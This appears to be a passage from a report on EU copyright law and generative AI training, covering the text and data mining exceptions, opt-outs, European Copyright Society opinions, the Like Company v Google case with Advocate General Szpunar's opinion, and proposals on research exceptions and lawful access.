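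In all three settings the input data largely determine what the model can do, but outsiders often cannot find out what those data were, partly because of commercial secrecy and legal uncertainty. Kretschmer and colleagues report that some legal departments tell developers to mine everything and then destroy the material, because nobody will be able to prove infringement from the model alone. Infringement is indeed hard to prove. Getty Images had trouble producing evidence that Stability AI had copied its pictures in Britain during training, and dropped that claim, according to DLA Piper's *Can AI training result in copyright infringement* (2026).

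The EU has responded to AI training with exceptions, opt-outs and duties to disclose training material. The exceptions require lawful access, so publishers who control access to a work can also control its use for machine learning. The opt-out lets them withdraw works already online from commercial machine learning. Kretschmer and colleagues expect these rules to lead to a machine-learning sector in which developers license everything, and they fear this would harm competition, innovation and science.

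Some mining is already licensed, since Stober and Dornis mention content owners who negotiate paid licences. "Fully licensed" still seems too strong, because Article 4 covers everything that nobody has reserved. The paper also attributes the power of a few large companies to legal uncertainty, because only they can afford the lawsuits. Licensing would reduce that uncertainty, but the same companies could best afford the licences, so they seem to benefit either way.

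### Is generative training text and data mining?

Everything so far assumes that training a model counts as mining. Sebastian Stober, a computer scientist in Magdeburg, and Tim Dornis, a law professor in Hannover, argue that training generative AI does not. They made the case in a German book in 2024 and summarised it in their 2025 article.

They argue that mining looks for patterns to learn something from them, while generative training approximates the probability distribution of its data to produce more material of the same kind. On this view, mining includes software that identifies the chords in a recording but not software that composes songs. If they are right, neither exception applies to generative training, and both developers and universities would need consent from every rightholder, including those who never opted out.

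Their distinction has merit, because a song generator benefits from the expression in its training data as well as from facts about music. This weakens the argument that, because copyright does not protect facts, training falls entirely outside it.

It is less convincing as a reading of Article 4. The directive's definition of text and data mining covers any automated analysis that generates information such as patterns and correlations, and it does not exclude analysis aimed at a creative product. Stober and Dornis add that a generative model cannot directly be used to extract knowledge, but people use chatbots for that every day. The same model may both identify chords and write songs. The AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to respect Article 4 opt-outs, which would be odd if Article 4 never applied to them. Stober and Dornis answer that the Act is mainly about product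 safety. The question has been before the Court of Justice since 2025, in *Like Company v Google*.

Margoni's two 2018 papers and his later articles with Kretschmer appeared before the German book, so they contain no reply to it. The closest is the 2022 complaint that the definition of mining is too broad and covers nearly all machine learning. He and Kretschmer would therefore agree with the developers about what Article 4 covers, but would regret that anyone needs the exception.

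Another objection is that mining can harm authors financially. Under international law, an exception must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its author's interests. Mezzi, Mertzani and colleagues (2025) infer in *Who Owns the Output?* that the mining exception cannot justify copying that leads to products that compete with the originals. A translator who loses commissions to a system trained on her translations has this kind of grievance, but neither Article 3 nor Article 4 entitles her to payment. She can opt out of commercial mining, but she has little bargaining power because the system hardly suffers without her work.

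Margoni and Kretschmer do not really answer this objection. Their proposals concern access, transparency and the freedom to analyse, and they treat licence fees mainly as a cost to developers. One could fairly reply that copyright has never protected authors from competitors who take only facts and ideas, but that reply does not cover models that have also learned from the expression. In 2018 Margoni had noted that the answer might depend on why one thinks copyright exists. He wrote that a theory based on the author's labour could favour rightholders more than a strictly utilitarian one, and he left the matter for further research.

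## Opinions for the EU's courts and lawmakers, 2025 and 2026

Margoni helped draft four opinions for the European Copyright Society (ECS) in 2025 and 2026, one of which, from 2025, again dealt with payment for authors. The ECS was founded in 2012, and its members are academics from various European countries. No company, publisher or authors' group funds or instructs it. A small committee drafts each opinion, which states the view of a majority of the members. An ECS opinion is weaker evidence of Margoni's own views than an article he wrote himself, because he may have given way to colleagues on some points.

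### Training, opt-outs and pay

According to CREATe's *Opinion by the European Copyright Society on Generative AI* (2025), Margoni drafted the society's *Copyright and Generative AI* (2025) with five other members: Séverine Dusollier, Péter Mezei, Ole-Andreas Rognstad, João Pedro Quintais and Martin Kretschmer, then the society's chair.

They wanted the EU to settle how much of generative AI the mining exceptions cover. In their view, Articles 3 and 4 can cover some of the copying in training, but not every step from assembling a dataset to producing an image for a user. They said the EU should decide for each stage whether anyone copies a work or communicates it to the public, and who is liable. This is more cautious than Margoni and Kretschmer's complaint in 2022 that the definition of mining takes in nearly all machine learning. The two positions are compatible, because the definition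 may cover analysing a text without covering what a chatbot later does with it.

The ECS also saw a possible loophole. A Hamburg court had let LAION, a non-profit that assembles image datasets, rely on the research exception, which rightholders cannot opt out of. A company might then leave the copying to a research body and use the results commercially. Later that year, *An EU Copyright Framework for Research*, the ECS opinion by Sganga, Geiger and colleagues (2025), called this danger fictitious, because a company that takes over such a dataset still needs a licence for any work whose owner has opted out. Margoni is the only person who drafted both opinions. The licence argument works for datasets, but less well for finished models. If a model contains no protected passages, nobody needs a licence to pass it on, so a company could still benefit from training that rightholders could not refuse.

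The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on the safety of AI products, adds two copyright duties for providers of general-purpose models (summarised in Kochetkov, 2026, *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*). Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect opt-outs. Article 53(1)(d) requires them to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. Both duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

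The ECS found both duties unclear. On opt-outs, it asked which technologies count, who may opt out, and when and where they must do so. For example, if a developer collected the same picture from a photographer's website and an agency's in January, and only the photographer adds a reservation in March, it is unclear whether the developer has to drop the picture. On the summary, the ECS asked what providers must include and how far it helps to establish lawful access. Kochetkov points out that rightholders cannot inspect the training data, so the summary is their only routine source of information, but legislators designed it for regulators. The photographer may learn from it what kinds of source a developer used, but not whether the training data included her picture.

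The ECS's last recommendation is that authors and performers receive fair pay whenever someone exploits their work in generative AI, including when a rightholder has opted out or licensed a dataset. Because licence fees go to the rightholder, often a publisher, the ECS suggests that the Commission consider remuneration rights, which entitle authors to payment by law. A translator whose work helped to train a competing system could then claim a share without bargaining for it. This partly answers the objection that Margoni and Kretschmer had left largely unanswered, though the ECS does not say how much anyone should pay.

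The Commission has since opened a call for evidence on a "targeted initiative" in copyright. GESAC (2026), which represents 32 authors' societies, welcomed it in June as a first step towards new legislation.

### Like Company v Google

The Hungarian firm Like Company runs a free, advertising-funded news website about Lake Balaton. In July 2023 the site reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. Someone later asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, to summarise the article. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), the summary included details that were not in the article, describing a pool 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, and critics who feared for the dolphins and the environment. It also gave the pool's volume as 1,000 cubic metres, which does not match those measurements.

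Like Company sued Google in Hungary over the chatbot's use of its articles between June 2023 and May 2024. It relies on the press publishers' right in Article 15 of the CDSM Directive, rather than claiming copyright in the articles. This right lets publishers control the copying and making available of their publications by online services. It is meant to protect the publisher's investment, so it exists alongside any copyright the journalist holds. It lasts two years and does not cover hyperlinks or "very short extracts".

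The Hungarian court referred four questions to the Court of Justice in April 2025. Two ask whether a chatbot's answers reproduce press articles or make them available to the public. The others ask whether training a model on the articles is reproduction and whether the mining exception permits it.

A model is trained on a fixed collection of text, so one whose training ended in June 2023 contains nothing about Kozsó's announcement in July. Gemini can still summarise the announcement because it can search the web when a user asks. It retrieves the article, adds the text to the user's question and generates an answer from both, a process called retrieval-augmented generation. Leaving the article out of the training data would therefore not prevent such summaries. Retrieving the article does not normally change the model, so the system has to retrieve it again for the next user.

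Margoni drafted *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* (2026) with Mezei, Kretschmer and Alexander Peukert. They urged the Court to be cautious. They considered the complaint plausible but called the reference "factually murky", because the Hungarian court had confused chatbots, language models and search engines. It had also confused training with answering, and authors' copyright with the publishers' right.

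They worried more that a rash decision might push Europe towards a "licensing economy", in which mainly non-European multinationals offer AI as a service. Such an economy would not settle whether creators had consented or how to share the revenue. Kretschmer, Margoni and Oruç had made much the same prediction about machine learning in 2024.

### The Advocate General's opinion

An Advocate General gives the Court of Justice independent advice, which the judges need not follow. Maciej Szpunar gave his advice in this case on 3 November (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). He also discussed the questions he considered hypothetical, but described some of his views on them as provisional.

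| Point | ECS | Szpunar |
|---|---|---|
| Admissibility | Doubtful, because the reference confuses the technology and the rights at stake | Admissible overall, but not the two training questions |
| Training questions | Separate from the chatbot's use of articles, on which the Court should concentrate | Hypothetical, because nothing suggests that Google trained on these articles and training is not an "online use" |
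| Mining exception | Covers some training operations, but its exact scope needs study (2025 opinion) | Permits training as a rule |
| Retrieval | The Court must first understand the technology and the meaning of "online use" | An online use, which can infringe in two ways |

Szpunar and the ECS gave the Court nearly the same practical advice, which was to rule on the answers and leave training for another case. He did not necessarily take the idea from the ECS, since any careful reader of the file could have noticed that it contained no evidence about training.

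Szpunar holds that a developer reproduces works in training and so needs an exception, which Article 4 provides. He concludes that the three-step test, the international limit on exceptions, does not require a narrower reading of that article. His view contradicts that of Stober and Dornis, who argue that generative training is not mining. He also differs from Bonadio and Guadamuz, who argue in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (2026), an article funded by Google, that training is not reproduction as such because a model encodes statistical patterns. Szpunar's reading is close to that of Margoni and Kretschmer, who also describe the law as requiring an exception but regret that it does.

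According to the CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Spanish version of the Court's press release, it matters for retrieval whether the chatbot got around an effective barrier, such as a paywall, to reach the article. It also matters whether the answer merely relates facts or reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. The provider is liable if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them.

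Gemini may therefore report that Kozsó wants to bring dolphins to the lake, but it may not retell the article so closely that nobody needs to open it, even in different words. If Gemini had evaded a paywall to reach the article, Google would probably still be liable even if the answer gave only bare facts, because the copy made to produce the answer would already infringe. Margoni and Kretschmer's complaint about lawful access therefore applies to chatbots too.

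Like Company may still lose. According to Rijo, Szpunar thought the company's one example did not appear to meet the test. A summary with so many invented details can hardly replace the article.

Google had argued that publishers who leave their articles open to everyone implicitly agree to this use. Szpunar disagreed, because Google's bots collect pages for both its search engine and its chatbot, and a publisher that blocks them may suffer in the search results. He also writes that his approach leaves publishers in a strong bargaining position, because chatbots need news. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) disputes this, using Szpunar's own point about blocking. A publisher that blocks Google risks losing most of its readers, while a chatbot that loses one publisher can retrieve the news from another. Schrepel counts 34 statements about the market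 in the opinion, 18 of which cite no source. None cites a competition authority, although five such authorities have examined dealings between publishers and Google since 2020. The criticism is convincing for Google, but less so for chatbot companies without a large search engine, because publishers lose little by blocking their bots.

Before the opinion appeared, Guadamuz (2026) also criticised one of Szpunar's lines of questioning at the March hearing, calling it "particularly problematic" in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*. Judging by the title, he feared that the distinction between training and output would collapse, but Szpunar kept the two apart.

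A ruling against Google could force it to pay for press content, according to Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026). The Court had not ruled by early December 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as under deliberation since the day of the opinion. After the Court interprets the law, the Hungarian court must decide whether Google infringed it, and courts elsewhere in the EU must follow the same interpretation.

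### The right to republish research

Margoni has also made proposals to lawmakers on behalf of scientists. In July 2025 he, Caterina Sganga, Martin Senftleben and Kacper Szkalej called for an EU-wide secondary publication right in *Towards a European Research Freedom Act* (Sganga, Margoni and colleagues, 2025). Their companion article with the same main title (Senftleben, Szkalej and colleagues, 2025) deals with exceptions for research.

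Eighteen members signed the ECS opinion on research, which makes similar proposals. The opinion adds only limited independent support for them, because Sganga, Margoni and Senftleben helped to draft all three texts and had also worked on the 2024 study for the European Commission on which the proposals build.

A secondary publication right lets scientists put their own work online free of charge, whatever they have agreed with the publisher. If a biologist at a Belgian university publishes publicly funded research in a subscription journal and her contract forbids her to post the article, Belgian law makes that clause void. Six months after publication, she may post the accepted manuscript (the version after peer review but before typesetting), as long as she names the journal. A Belgian historian would have to wait a year, as would a biologist in Germany. The Belgian biologist's right would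 not cover a book chapter.

Germany, France, Belgium, Austria, the Netherlands and Bulgaria had introduced the right by 2025, and EIFL, an organisation that works with libraries, now also lists Slovenia. Sganga and colleagues report that scientists have made only moderate use of it. Many people in research and publishing are unaware of it, and it has helped only where the law of one of these countries governs the publishing contract, while international journals often choose another law.

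The ECS wants an EU right that no contract can exclude. It favours a right that covers more than journal articles, and sees no objective reason to limit it to publicly funded work, because the publisher does not pay for the research in either case.

Publishers object that a free copy competes with the one they sell. They want a waiting period so that they can earn money from an article before the free copy appears. They also oppose free circulation of the final typeset version, because it could completely replace the version they sell and give them less reason to invest in review and editing. Limiting free copies to non-commercial use would protect publishers from rivals who exploit those copies.

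Sganga and colleagues answer that subscribers now pay mainly for a searchable database with linked data and other services, rather than for single articles. That is plausible for a publisher with thousands of journals, but much less so for a learned society with one. They give no figures for lost subscriptions and ask the EU to assess the effects before it settles the details. They also acknowledge scientists' concern that an author forced to publish under a permissive licence loses control over how others use the work. A right to republish leaves the choice to the author, unless a funder makes republication compulsory.

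### A general exception for research

EU law has had an exception for scientific research since 2001, but it is optional and varies between member states. This makes it harder for historians in different countries to share copies of the same letters. The exception also covers only non-commercial use, which is a problem when a university later decides to sell the results.

The ECS proposes one mandatory exception for the whole EU. It would cover copying as well as sharing within a research group, apply to software, and override contracts. The ECS would drop the non-commercial condition, leaving the three-step test as the main limit. That change might replace one uncertainty with another, because researchers would have to show that their project does not unreasonably harm rightholders. The ECS would remove part of the difficulty by declaring that research always meets the test's first step,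 which requires a "special case".

On text and data mining, the ECS asks the EU to reconsider leaving independent researchers and investigative journalists out of Article 3, and to clarify whether scientists may share their stored copies with colleagues elsewhere.

A planned law on the European Research Area (ERA), the EU's common market for research, might include some of these measures. In its *Submission to the open consultation on the ERA Act* (January 2026), COMMUNIA, an association that defends the public domain, called for both a secondary publication right and a mandatory research exception. At the time, it expected the Commission to propose the law towards the end of the year.

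### What makes access lawful

The European Copyright Society's *The concept of lawful access and its implications for user freedoms* followed in July 2026. Margoni is the first of its five authors, who include Kretschmer and Quintais. The CDSM Directive does not define lawful access, and the Court has sometimes interpreted similar conditions strictly. In *ACI Adam*, for example, it held that the private copying exception does not cover copies made from pirated sources.

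The ECS fears that courts will treat access as lawful only when the rightholder has authorised it. The exceptions would then help only people who already had permission.

In the ECS's view, users may not bypass effective technical protection, and they must respect valid opt-outs and enforceable contract terms. Szpunar later gave the same advice on technical protection for chatbots. Within those limits, a court should consider whether the material is freely available online, what the user knew, the purpose of the use and which fundamental rights are at stake. The ECS asks for particular leniency towards scientific research, so that universities do not have to verify the origin of every file.

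On this approach, a linguist who collects texts from open websites would probably have lawful access even if someone had posted a few of them without permission. Most of the criteria would count against a company that knowingly downloads a pirated library to train a commercial model. The outcome is less clear for a journalist who mines leaked documents, because she knows that the owner objects but can invoke freedom of expression. Flexible criteria suit a dispute over a single source, but a developer with millions of files cannot apply them to each file and would need simpler rules.
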